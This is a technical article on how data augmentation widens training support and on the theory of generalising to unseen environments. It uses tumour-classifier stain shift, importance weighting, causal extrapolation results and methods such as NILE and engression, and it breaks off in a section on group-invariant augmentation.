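# Data augmentation as a way to widen training data and generalise to unseen environments

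## Inputs, environments and what augmentation adds

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies or combinations of its training examples, usually alongside the originals. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after being flipped left to right or darkened a little, so the copy can keep the original's label without new annotation. Practitioners use augmentation to get more out of a small data set. They also use it to prepare a model for settings that supplied none of its training data, where it is less obvious why it should help. One explanation is that the altered copies widen the range of inputs that training covers, so fewer inputs from a new setting fall outside it.

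### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Pathologists stain tissue with dyes before they examine it, and laboratories differ in their dyes, timings and scanners. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals into about 450,000 small square patches. They trained a neural network on patches from three of the hospitals to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The network was right 93.2% of the time on other patches from those hospitals, though these came from the same slides as the training patches, so the figure may overstate its accuracy. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which the team had chosen because its patches looked most unlike the rest. Guessing would give 50%.

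To check whether the fifth hospital's tissue was simply harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the problem was unfamiliar slides rather than harder tissue. Based on earlier work, they name staining as the main source of variation between these hospitals.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun with similar results: 96.6% on patches held back from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. That run already used one augmentation, random flips. Flipping changes a patch's orientation but not its colours, so it did not expose the network to new stains.

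Much larger models still have this problem. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built classifiers on four pathology foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large collections of tissue images. They fixed a threshold on one data set to flag at least 94% of the slides with atypical or worse lesions. At a Spanish hospital, the threshold still flagged the lesions, but the share of benign slides correctly cleared fell from 0.48–0.53 to 0.00–0.07. The team attributes the drop to image acquisition. Colour is apparently only part of the cause, since normalising it met the team's target for just two of the four models.

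Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, isolated the effect of the stain by recolouring the same colorectal cancer slides to imitate four staining conditions. They ran 306 classifiers on the recoloured slides and scored each by its area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Each classifier's score varied across the four conditions by between 0.007 and 0.079. The stain does affect performance, but the effect is modest compared with the collapse at the Spanish hospital, so "a different stain" often refers to several differences at once.

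### Covariates, environments and risk

A model's inputs are its covariates, written $X$; in the tumour case they are the pixels of a patch. The thing it predicts is the label or response, written $Y$: tumour or no tumour. An environment is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one wildlife camera. (Many papers write "domain" for the same thing.)

Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture $P_{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of environment $d$ and $q_d$ is its share. Domain generalisation means training on one or more environments and doing well on others that were absent from training. They distinguish this from subpopulation shift, where every test environment occurs in training and only the shares change.

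Ordinary training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the examples at hand,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it produced the tumour figures of Koh and colleagues above. The average estimates the risk, meaning the expected loss, on the training distribution. It carries no promise about any other distribution.

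A more demanding aim is to keep down the worst-case risk, which is the highest expected loss over a stated set of test distributions. For squared error, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, write the problem as

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{N}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

If the set $\mathcal{N}$ contains every distribution, no method can succeed. A common choice is to include all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. The distance used then determines whether $\mathcal{N}$ covers new kinds of input. Some distances allow only distributions that stay within the region the training data came from. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, also allows distributions that extend outside that region.

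Under covariate shift, the distribution of $X$ changes between training and test while the relation of $Y$ to $X$ stays the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the link between symptoms and disease stays the same. The stain example fits the definition if a pathologist who finds tumour in a pale slide would also find it in a dark slide of the same tissue. This is a medical assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

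### Inside and outside the support

The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it puts probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it formally as the set of points for which every surrounding open set, however small, has positive probability.

Suppose that one number, the darkness of the stain, described a slide completely, and that the training hospitals produced values spread between 0 and 1. This range is the support of the training distribution. A new hospital with values between 0.8 and 1 has a different distribution but stays within this range. Christiansen and colleagues call this kind of shift support-reducing, even when the two supports coincide. A hospital with values between 0.8 and 1.5 has some slides outside the range, and one with values between 1.2 and 1.5 has all of them outside it. Both shifts are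 support-extending. Chen and Xia point out that the training distribution leaves the label probabilities for values above 1 arbitrary. More data from the same hospitals would not determine them.

A new environment can lie within the support of the training data. For example, the next hospital might stain its slides exactly as the first three do. Subpopulation shift is support-reducing by definition, because training already contains every test environment, whereas domain generalisation may or may not be.

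It is also hard to tell which case applies to real images. A colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 numbers, and any new patch differs somewhere from every old one. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, warn that the usual tests for a difference between two samples are poor at showing whether the supports differ too. However, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier to tell patches from the Spanish hospital from patches in the original data, and it scored 1.00, even on patches of plain fat. Such clean separation suggests the two sets of inputs hardly overlap, at least in the features the foundation models compute.

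### Reweighting the training examples

The classic remedy for covariate shift, importance weighting, requires no new labels. It gives each training example a weight equal to the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

so that inputs common at test time and rare in training count for more. Write $L(x)$ for the model's expected loss at input $x$, which under covariate shift is the same in both places. Then

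$$\int w(x)\,L(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx=\int L(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx,$$

and the weighted training loss estimates the test risk.

For example, suppose 90% of training slides are pale and 10% are dark, while the test hospital has half of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for pale slides and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dark ones. A model that is wrong on 5% of pale slides and 30% of dark slides has a training error of 7.5%. Its weighted error is 17.5%, which equals its error at the test hospital.

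Now suppose the test hospital's slides are 40% pale, 40% dark and 20% purple, and the training set has no purple slides. The weight for purple is 0.2/0, which is undefined. Setting it to a million would not help, because there are no purple training examples to apply it to. Training therefore reduces a weighted error that leaves out purple slides. That error is 14%, but the true error is 14% plus a fifth of the error rate on purple slides, so it could be anywhere from 14% to 34%.

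Fang and colleagues prove in general that whenever part of the test support with positive probability lies outside the training support, the weighted objective is smaller than the test risk for every model, provided the loss is always positive. They define support over pairs of input and label, so the theorem also covers labels that never occurred with a given input. They illustrate it with red and blue points in a two-by-two grid of squares, where training points come from the two left-hand squares and test points from all four. Weighting did well in one version of the problem and failed completely in another, because with training examples only on the left, its success depends on whether the right half happens to continue the pattern. They fix this by adding a few labelled examples from the uncovered region directly to the training data.

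Most work on weighting assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that this assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling. Recent methods still rely on it, including *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), which computes its weights in a learned representation.

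Even inside the support, weighting can work poorly because a few examples can dominate the average and make it noisy. Liu and colleagues take training inputs distributed uniformly over $[0,1]$ and test inputs with density $-\log x$, so the ratio of test to training density grows without limit near zero. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses the usual compromise of raising the ratio to a power below one, which reduces the noise but corrects less of the shift.

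Where the ratio stays below some constant $B$, weighting may be unnecessary. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) note in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that the squared error of an estimate on the test distribution is at most $B$ times its squared error on the training distribution. A flexible model that comes close to the right function on the training distribution therefore also comes close on the test distribution, without weights. This leaves rather few cases where weighting is useful, and they do not include shifts that extend the support.

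### What is in the augmented distribution

Augmentation can put examples where there were none. Draw a training example $(x,y)$, draw an alteration $t$ at random from some chosen family, and keep $(t(x),y)$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the altered copies and $\alpha$ their share of the training data. The model then trains on

$$P_{\text{aug}}=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{train}}+\alpha\,Q.$$

Methods that combine two examples fit the same formula with a different recipe for $Q$.

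For any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the support of this mixture is the union of the two supports. It is larger than the original support exactly when altered copies have a positive probability of falling outside it. The share $\alpha$ affects how much the new region counts in training, but not whether training covers it.

In the stain darkness example, shifting each value at random by up to 0.3 in either direction widens the covered range from $[0,1]$ to $[-0.3,1.3]$. This now includes a hospital at 1.2 but not one at 1.5. Halving every value instead adds many new examples, but they all fall between 0 and 0.5, which the original range already covers.

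A training set is a finite list of points, so almost any alteration adds new ones, but support is a property of the distribution that produced the list. If a collection of dog photographs has as many dogs facing left as right, flipping adds thousands of pictures that nobody took but that the same photographers could easily have taken. The flipped copies fill gaps within the support and may well be useful, but they do not extend it.

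Labels also need care, because inputs that only augmentation can produce get their labels solely from the augmentation rule. Darkening a slide gives the model correct examples from a region where it had none, provided the diagnosis stays the same. But if heavy darkening hides the tumour, the new examples are misleading, and the original data have none from that region to offset them.

The benefit of augmentation is easy to calculate in the ideal case. Liu and colleagues bound the ratio of test density to training density, which can otherwise be unlimited, by mixing a share $\alpha$ of test inputs into the training distribution. The density of the mixture is then at least $\alpha\,p_{\text{test}}(x)$ everywhere, so the ratio of test density to mixture density cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. Altered copies with the same distribution as the test inputs would have the same effect. If they made up half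 the training data, the ratio would be at most 2. If they also carried the right labels, the inequality of Xu and colleagues would then limit the squared error at the test hospital to twice the squared error on the augmented data. But Liu and colleagues have real test inputs to mix in, while someone augmenting for an unseen hospital has to guess what its slides look like.

### The coverage account and its rivals

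Others had found that rotations, crops and changes of saturation help image classifiers in unseen environments. Christiansen and colleagues view these methods as "ways to enlarge the support of the covariates", and add that a larger support has theoretical advantages. If augmentation helps by widening coverage, the gain should depend on which inputs the copies cover. Correctly labelled copies that cover the new environment's inputs should help there, while copies that extend the support in some other direction, like flipped patches at a hospital with a new stain, should do little.

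Better accuracy in a new environment does not establish that augmentation helped by widening the training data, because at least three other mechanisms could produce the same gain, alone or together. One is regularisation, in which the extra variety keeps the model from fitting chance features of individual examples. This would help in old and new environments alike. Another is learned invariance. A network trained on the same tissue in several colours under one label may come to ignore colour altogether, including colours that no copy had. The third is reweighting, which happens when some classes or environments get more copies than others. This could help even if every copy fell inside the original support.

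## Why inputs outside the training range are hard, and what covering them achieves

Christiansen and colleagues suggest in a side remark that augmentation works by enlarging the training support. Their paper is about a broader question, namely when training data contain enough information to choose a model for environments that differ from them. They find that this depends heavily on whether the new environments stay within the training support. Fairly mild conditions are enough if they do, but otherwise no method has a guarantee without a strong assumption about the shape of the function being learned.

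### New environments as interventions

Christiansen and colleagues describe the source of the data with a structural causal model, a list of assignments that produce each variable from other variables and random noise. In its simplest form it is

$$H:=\varepsilon_H,\qquad X:=h_2(H,\varepsilon_X),\qquad Y:=f(X)+h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y).$$

Let $X$ be the dose of fertiliser on a field and $Y$ the yield. $H$ stands for hidden variables that can affect both, such as the quality of the soil, if farmers with poor soil use more fertiliser. The function $f$ is the causal function, which describes what the dose itself does to the yield. The rest of the yield, $\xi_Y=h_1(H,\varepsilon_Y)$, averages zero and comes from soil and luck. (Sometimes the response shapes the covariates instead, as when a tumour changes the look of the tissue. Many such models, though not all, can take the same form after some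 rewriting.)

A new environment is an intervention that replaces the assignment for $X$ and leaves the assignment for $Y$ unchanged. If an agricultural station sets doses by lottery, the intervention is confounding-removing, because the dose no longer depends on the soil. If every farmer instead adds 10 kilograms to the usual dose, the intervention is confounding-preserving, because farmers with poor soil still use more. Either kind can keep doses within the range farmers already used or take them beyond it.

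The aim is again to minimise the worst-case risk, but interventions now generate the test distributions. A minimax solution is a predictor $f_\diamond$ that minimises the highest value of $\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}[(Y-f_\diamond(X))^2]$ over the set of interventions, where $M(i)$ is the model after intervention $i$. Unlike in worst-case training over nearby distributions, the test distributions need not be close to the training distribution, but the interventions leave the mechanism behind $Y$ unchanged.

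Generalising outside the training range is hard because several models can produce the same training distribution but imply different effects for an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues therefore count generalisation as possible only if a single function can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable worst-case risk in every model that fits the training distribution.

### Shifts that stay inside the support

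For any predictor $f_\diamond$, the risk under intervention $i$ splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[(f(X)-f_\diamond(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\xi_Y^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{M(i)}\big[\xi_Y\,(f(X)-f_\diamond(X))\big].$$

When a lottery sets the doses, $X$ is independent of $\xi_Y$ and the last term vanishes. No function can then do better than $f$, whose risk is $\mathbb{E}[\xi_Y^2]$. Since $f$ has the same risk under every other intervention, it is a minimax solution whenever the set contains at least one intervention that removes confounding.

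If every intervention preserves the confounding, another function may perform better than $f$, because a high dose is still evidence of poor soil. This advantage depends on guessing the interventions correctly. In a linear example from Christiansen and colleagues, a function tuned to shifts of up to $K$ becomes arbitrarily worse than $f$ as the shifts grow beyond $K$.

Their sufficient condition for support-reducing interventions has two parts. The training distribution must determine $f$ at every point of the support, and the interventions must either all preserve the confounding or include one that removes it. The proof treats these cases separately:

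- Suppose that all of them preserve it. Someone who knows $f$ on the support can subtract $f(X)$ from $Y$ and recover how the rest of the yield varies with the dose. The effect of 10 extra kilograms is then a calculation: shift the doses, read off $f$ at the new doses, and add the rest back. Reading off $f$ works because the new doses are still in the support. This gives the test distributions themselves, and choosing the best function for them is then an ordinary minimisation.
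- Suppose that one of them removes it. Then $f$ is a minimax solution, and the training distribution already reveals $f$ everywhere a test input can fall.

Staying inside the support does not guarantee generalisation. With a single normally distributed dose, a linear effect and no further variables, the data cannot separate the dose's effect from the soil's, so they do not determine $f$. Generalisation can also fail under some interventions even when the data do determine $f$. Christiansen and colleagues construct a family of models in which changing the scale of $H$ leaves the training distribution unchanged. If an intervention sets $X$ to a multiple of $H$, the relation of $Y$ to $X$ then depends on this unknown scale.

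### Shifts that leave the support

From here on, suppose the training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target is $x^2$, without noise. As with the stain values earlier, unlimited data would determine the target on $[0,1]$ but not outside it, for example at $-0.5$ or $1.5$.

Christiansen and colleagues formalise this as an impossibility theorem. Suppose $f$ may be any continuous function and the interventions reach a region with some volume outside the support. Then for every predictor and every number $c$, there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly and under which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at least $c$.

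The proof constructs that model. Suppose a fifth of the test inputs fall in an uncovered interval. For any predictor, we can choose a rival target that agrees with the true one on the support, exceeds the prediction by 5 throughout the uncovered interval, and connects the two regions continuously. The rival fits all the training data, and under it the predictor's squared error averages at least $0.2\times 25=5$. Increasing the gap from 5 to 50 raises this bound to 500. With noise, the argument still holds and the arithmetic changes only slightly.

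Ruling out such alternatives requires restricting the class of functions. Christiansen and colleagues assume that any two candidate functions that agree on the support agree everywhere. Knowing $f$ on the support then means knowing it at the new inputs, so the conditions from the previous case are also sufficient for support-extending interventions, by the same proof. Quadratic functions have this property, so if the target is known to be quadratic, data on $[0,1]$ determine its value at 1,000. Differentiable functions that continue along a straight line outside the support also have it, but continuous functions in general do not.

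A weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that no candidate function has a slope steeper than $K$, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a possible test input to the nearest point of the support. Two candidates that agree at that nearest point can each move by at most $K\delta$ on the way to the test input, so they end up at most $2K\delta$ apart. If all interventions remove the confounding, the worst-case risk of any candidate that is right on the support therefore exceeds the best possible by at most

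$$4\delta^2K^2.$$

If some of the interventions leave confounding in place, the guarantee has an extra term, $4\delta K\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\xi_Y)}$. The guarantee is useful close to the support but soon becomes worthless further away.

A second impossibility result is closer to the usual setting of domain generalisation. Suppose that environments differ in some upstream variable $A$, such as the price of fertiliser, which affects the dose through an unknown function $g$: $X:=g(A)+h_2(H,\varepsilon_X)$. Even if the yield is known to be linear in the dose, generalising to new prices is impossible when $g$ may be any continuous function and there is hidden confounding, because the training data do not determine how far an unseen price will move the doses. If a predictor's slope is even slightly wrong, some $g$ that fits the data will move the doses far enough to make the error arbitrarily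 large. $A$ can also be a category, such as the hospital, and a category absent from training may put $X$ outside the training support.

### NILE: continuing in a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues explicitly adopt one of these restrictions in NILE, the "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator", a method for a single covariate. NILE fits a smooth curve over the observed range and continues it along the tangent at each end. It also uses an instrument, a variable that affects the yield only through the dose, as the price of fertiliser might.

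The curve is a weighted sum of spline functions, $B(x)^\top\theta$, and NILE chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{B}\theta\|^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf{P}_\delta(\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{B}\theta)\|^2+\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathbf{K}\theta.$$

The part multiplied by $\lambda$ is the portion of the errors that the instrument can predict (here $\delta$ is a smoothing parameter, not a distance). If the curve were the causal function, the instrument could not predict the errors, so a large value indicates confounding. The part multiplied by $\gamma$ penalises curvature. NILE uses the smallest $\lambda$ at which a 5% significance test no longer detects a link between the errors and the instrument.

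The simulations used 200 observations and 100 randomly drawn causal functions per setting, with test inputs fixed at values increasingly far from the training range. A standard nonparametric instrumental-variable method did slightly better than NILE inside the range but worse under strong interventions outside it. Without confounding, NILE matched ordinary regression with the same linear extrapolation. Most of these tests favoured NILE because the causal functions were linear outside the training range. When the functions curved there instead, performance fell as the curvature grew, although extrapolating linearly still helped.

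The target $x^2$ keeps curving outside $[0,1]$. A perfect fit on $[0,1]$ has slope 0 at the left end and slope 2 at the right, so extending it along its tangents gives 0 on $[-1,0]$ and $2x-1$ on $[1,2]$. The mean squared error is 0.2 on each interval. This is much better than "arbitrarily bad", but more data from $[0,1]$ would never reduce it.

NILE involves no augmentation. The paper interprets augmentation in one paragraph of its related-work review and proves no theorem about it. Its results would still favour a wider support, because generalisation inside the support does not require the assumption that functions agreeing there agree everywhere. Augmented copies that extend the support only part of the way to the test inputs still reduce $\delta$. In the example, the slope of $x^2$ is at most 2 between $-1$ and 1, so for test inputs in $[-1,0]$, where $\delta$ is 1, the bound is $4\times1^2\times2^2=16$.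 If correctly labelled copies extended the coverage down to $-0.9$, $\delta$ would be 0.1 and the bound 0.16.

But the theorems concern data that the structural model generated, whereas an augmented copy gets its label from a rule that somebody wrote. With hidden confounding, for instance, the copy keeps a label that the hidden variable helped to produce. So the argument still needs to link the risk on augmented data to the risk in a new environment.

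### What correctly labelled copies guarantee

Let $p_{\text{aug}}$ be the density of inputs in the augmented data and $L(x)\ge 0$ the model's expected loss at input $x$. Suppose that the labels of the copies are correct, in the sense that an input has the same distribution of labels in the augmented data as in the new environment. Then $L(x)$ is the same in both. If also $p_{\text{test}}(x)\le B\,p_{\text{aug}}(x)$ for every $x$, then

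$$R_{\text{test}}=\int L(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx\ \le\ B\int L(x)\,p_{\text{aug}}(x)\,dx=B\,R_{\text{aug}}.$$

This extends Xu and colleagues' bound from squared estimation error to any non-negative loss. No finite $B$ works if the new environment has inputs in a region where the augmented data have none.

Suppose we know that the target $x^2$ is even, meaning that it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If we flip the sign of half the training inputs and keep their labels, the augmented inputs have density 1/2 on $[-1,1]$. A new environment with inputs uniform on $[-1,0]$ has density 1 there, so $B=2$, and its risk is at most twice the augmented risk. A flexible model that fits the augmented distribution perfectly therefore also fits the new environment perfectly. The augmented data still doesn't cover inputs in $[1,2]$, so the bound gives no guarantee there.

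Reflection added no observations of the target at negative inputs. The new labels were correct because the target is known to be even, and a model that took $|x|$ as its input would have built in the same assumption without any copies. Augmentation therefore also relies on an assumption about the function. The practical difference is that augmentation puts the assumption in the data, so any learning method can use it.

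When the assumption is wrong, the bound fails without any sign of it in training. If the target were $x^3$, the copy at $-0.5$ would carry the label 0.125 instead of the correct $-0.125$. A flexible model could learn $|x|^3$, which would have zero risk on the augmented data but a mean squared error of $4/7$, or about 0.57, on $[-1,0]$. A model that always predicted 0 would have a quarter of that error there, $1/7$.

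Wider coverage can also have a price when the labels are right. Suppose that the model can only fit straight lines. The best line for $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is $x-1/6$, and after reflection it is the constant $1/3$. The mean squared errors are:

| Inputs | Line fitted to the original data | Line fitted to the augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| $[0,1]$, the original range | 0.006 | 0.089 |
| $[-1,0]$, newly covered | 1.34 | 0.089 |
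| $[1,2]$, still uncovered | 1.34 | 4.76 |

The error in the newly covered environment falls by a factor of 15 and stays within the bound of $2\times0.089$. In the original range, the error is 16 times higher than before because one line now has to fit both halves. Augmentation also increases the error considerably on $[1,2]$. The bound allows this because it applies only to inputs that the augmented data cover.

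Partial coverage gives a partial guarantee. If a share $u$ of the test inputs is uncovered and the loss never exceeds $M$, then

$$R_{\text{test}}\le B\,R_{\text{aug}}+uM,$$

where $B$ now refers only to the covered inputs. Say that a classifier is wrong on 2% of augmented slides, that $B=3$, and that the augmented data cover 90% of the slides at a new hospital. Its error rate there is at most 6% plus 10%. Reducing the uncovered share may then be worth more than lowering the error on the slides already covered.

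The bound has two weaknesses in practice. First, $B$ multiplies the label noise as well as the model's error. If the noise has variance 1, even a perfect model has $R_{\text{aug}}=1$, and $B=2$ only guarantees a test risk of at most 2. For squared error, Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the bound to the distance between the model and the true function. Second, $R_{\text{aug}}$ is an expected loss, which can be much higher than the loss on the training examples. A thousand noisy examples and their thousand reflections contain only a thousand independent draws of the noise, so a model can overfit the combined set.

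The number of dimensions matters most. If 20 independent input features each have a density ratio of 2, their joint ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the bound is nearly useless even though $B$ is finite. For images, the bound is informative mainly when a few numbers, such as the darkness of a stain, describe how environments differ.

### What networks and trees do outside the support

If the training data doesn't cover a region and the modeller assumes nothing about it, predictions there depend on the learning method's default behaviour. Tree ensembles, which average many decision trees, typically predict a constant value beyond the edge of the training data, because they reuse the value from the nearest training inputs. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that this may be desirable, because the predictions then stay within the range of observed responses.

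ReLU networks, whose units compute $\max(0,wx+b)$, produce functions made of finitely many linear pieces, so the function eventually becomes a straight line in any direction away from the data. Such a network can follow $x^2$ closely on $[0,1]$ but not for arbitrarily large $x$. The training data also do not determine which line the function will follow. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,x-1.2)$ outputs zero for every training input in $[0,1]$, so the weight on its output does not affect the training loss. Unless a penalty shrinks that weight, it stays at its random starting value, which determines how much the unit bends the function at 1.2.

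Shen and Meinshausen found this variation in real data when they predicted one air pollutant from another, training only on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. They used networks of 3 to 9 layers and trained each design ten times from different random starts. With ordinary least-squares regression, all the networks did well inside the training range, but their predictions varied widely as soon as the inputs were outside it, and deeper networks varied more.

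### Assumptions that permit extrapolation without new data

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups: a formula for the whole function, a property such as smoothness or periodicity that carries over from the support, and a mechanism behind the data. Their own assumption, which is of the second kind, is that the function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the support than inside it. They use this to calculate upper and lower limits on the function's values outside the support.

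Extrapolation depends heavily on which derivative is assumed to stay within its training range. On $[0,1]$, the slope of $x^2$ runs from 0 to 2. If the slope stayed in that range everywhere, the value at $-0.5$ would lie between $-1$ and 0. The true value is 0.25, because the function turns upwards to the left of zero, and nothing in the data indicates this. The second derivative, however, is 2 throughout, and assuming it stays at 2 gives the exact function at every input. We cannot tell from the training data which of these two assumptions is safe.

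**Additive structure.** Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions that are sums of separate functions of each feature. Suppose that training covers pale thin slides, pale thick slides and dark thin slides, but no dark thick ones. If a model's score is the sum of a stain effect and a thickness effect, then

$$s(\text{dark, thick})=s(\text{dark, thin})+s(\text{pale, thick})-s(\text{pale, thin}).$$

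The three covered combinations determine the fourth. This handles new combinations of familiar values but not new values such as purple, and it fails if thickness matters more in dark slides than in pale ones. Dong and Ma also show that some restriction is necessary, because two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution and differ sharply on a wider one.

**Noise before the nonlinearity.** Regression usually assumes $Y=g(X)+\eta$, with noise added to the output of $g$. Shen and Meinshausen consider $Y=g(X+\eta)$ instead, where the noise shifts the input. If the largest training input is 1 and $\eta$ can be as large as 0.3, some responses observed at $x=1$ are values of $g$ at inputs near 1.3. The training data then in effect include correct responses to inputs beyond the training range, but don't record what those inputs were.

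Engression is a method for recovering this information. It trains a network to reproduce the whole distribution of $Y$ at each $x$, because the mean alone would average the information away. The loss compares an observed response with random draws from the network. It decreases as the draws get closer to the response. It also decreases as the draws get farther from each other, which keeps them from all taking the same value.

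Shen and Meinshausen prove that if $g$ is strictly increasing or decreasing, nonlinear and smooth enough, and the noise is symmetric with a maximum of $\eta_{\max}$, then engression recovers $g$ up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the largest training input, so more noise allows further extrapolation. Under the usual model $Y=g(X)+\eta$, the same assumptions give no limit on the error outside the support. On the air-pollution data, engression stayed accurate for some distance past the edge of the training range before it drifted off, using the same network designs whose predictions scattered under ordinary regression.

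The engression paper also analyses the case where the noise comes after the nonlinearity. In its example, the true function is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. Engression then converges to the straight line through the function's values at those two inputs, which is a sensible fallback but not the true function.

Augmenting data by adding random noise to inputs does not reproduce this effect. An augmented pair $(x+\eta,\,g(x))$ keeps the original input's label, which amounts to assuming that $g$ is flat near $x$. In the pre-additive model, the response changes with the shifted input.

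**Extreme-value conditions.** Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, are interested in predictors like temperature, where a future value may exceed everything on record. Their method rescales $X$ and $Y$ so that both follow the same standard distribution, the Laplace distribution. They then assume that for large rescaled values $x^*$ the median response is close to

$$a x^*+b\,(x^*)^{\beta},\qquad -1\le a\le 1,\quad 0\le\beta<1,$$

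fit this formula near the edge of the data, and transform back. They show that the assumption holds for many models, including ones with ordinary additive noise, which engression cannot extrapolate.

They prove that the relative error of the predicted median shrinks to zero as the threshold for "large" rises, up to some limit beyond the data. That limit depends on the distributions, and is infinite for some heavy-tailed ones but finite for normal ones. A small relative error can still be a large absolute error when the response is very large.

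The theorem also requires that $X$ and $Y$ have no upper limit, so the new inputs lie outside the finite sample but still inside the support of the training distribution. Progression can handle values more extreme than any in the sample, but not values that the training distribution could never produce, such as 1.5 when inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) uses **bilinear transduction**, which predicts the output for a new input from a training input and the difference between the two. If the training inputs cover $[0,1]$, the input 1.5 is outside the range, but it equals the training input 1 plus a difference of 0.5. The training data contains the input 1 and many pairs of inputs that are 0.5 apart, so only the combination is new. The method assumes that the prediction is bilinear, meaning a sum of products in which one factor depends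 on the training input and the other on the difference.

With a single product, $f(x'+\Delta)=u(x')\,v(\Delta)$, the missing value follows from known ones:

$$f(1.5)=\frac{f(1)\,f(1)}{f(0.5)}.$$

For the function $2^x$ this gives $4/1.414\approx2.83$, which is correct. For $x^2$ it gives $1/0.25=4$, but the right answer is 2.25. The method can recover $x^2$ once it uses three products, one for each term in the expansion $(x'+\Delta)^2=x'^2+2x'\Delta+\Delta^2$. Like the degree of a polynomial, the number of products has to be large enough to represent the true function and small enough for the data to determine the fit.

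**Sparse or moderate shifts.** In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) constrain the shift and put few constraints on the function. They separate what determines the label from what changes between environments, and ask when the label can still be identified from a single input outside the support. This is possible when the shift is moderate compared with the differences between classes. If two classes lie 10 units apart, an image is still nearest to its own class after a new camera moves it by 2, but may not be after a move of 6. It is also possible when the shift is sparse, meaning that it changes only a few pixels. However garish a sticker over one corner of a photograph is, the rest of the picture still shows the dog. A new stain changes nearly every pixel of a slide, so only the moderate case could apply to the tumour classifier.

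## Rotations, crops, colour changes and other transformations that keep the label

A label-preserving transformation changes the input but leaves the correct label the same. Flipping the sign of $x$ while keeping the value of $x^2$ is a small example. For photographs, the usual ones are rotations, crops, flips and colour changes. As with the sign flip, using them assumes that the correct label does not depend on what they change.

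### Orbits and the augmented distribution

Most programs draw a new transformation $g$ each time they use an example $(x,y)$, apply it to the input, and take a training step on $(gx,y)$. Over 100 passes through the data, the network is therefore trained on about 100 versions of each picture.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, describe these transformations using groups. A group of transformations is a set in which applying two members in a row gives another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations through any angle form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, because two rotations of 20 degrees make 40. We can still keep rotations within 30 degrees by drawing from the full group and giving larger angles zero probability.

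The orbit of an input is everything that the group $\mathcal G$ can turn it into:

$$O_x=\{gx : g\in\mathcal G\}.$$

The orbit of a handwritten 5 under rotation is the set of images showing that 5 at every angle. A classifier is invariant if it gives the same answer for every image in an orbit.

Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of examples $z=(x,y)$, and let $gz$ mean $(gx,y)$. Each transformation turns $\mathcal D$ into a new distribution $g_*\mathcal D$, and the augmented distribution is the average of these over random draws $G$:

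$$\mathcal D_{\mathcal G}\circ\mathcal D=\mathbb E_{G\sim\mathcal D_{\mathcal G}}\big[G_*\mathcal D\big].$$

With $m$ examples and $n$ copies of each, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(w,g_jz_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. As $n$ grows, this approaches each example's average loss over its orbit.

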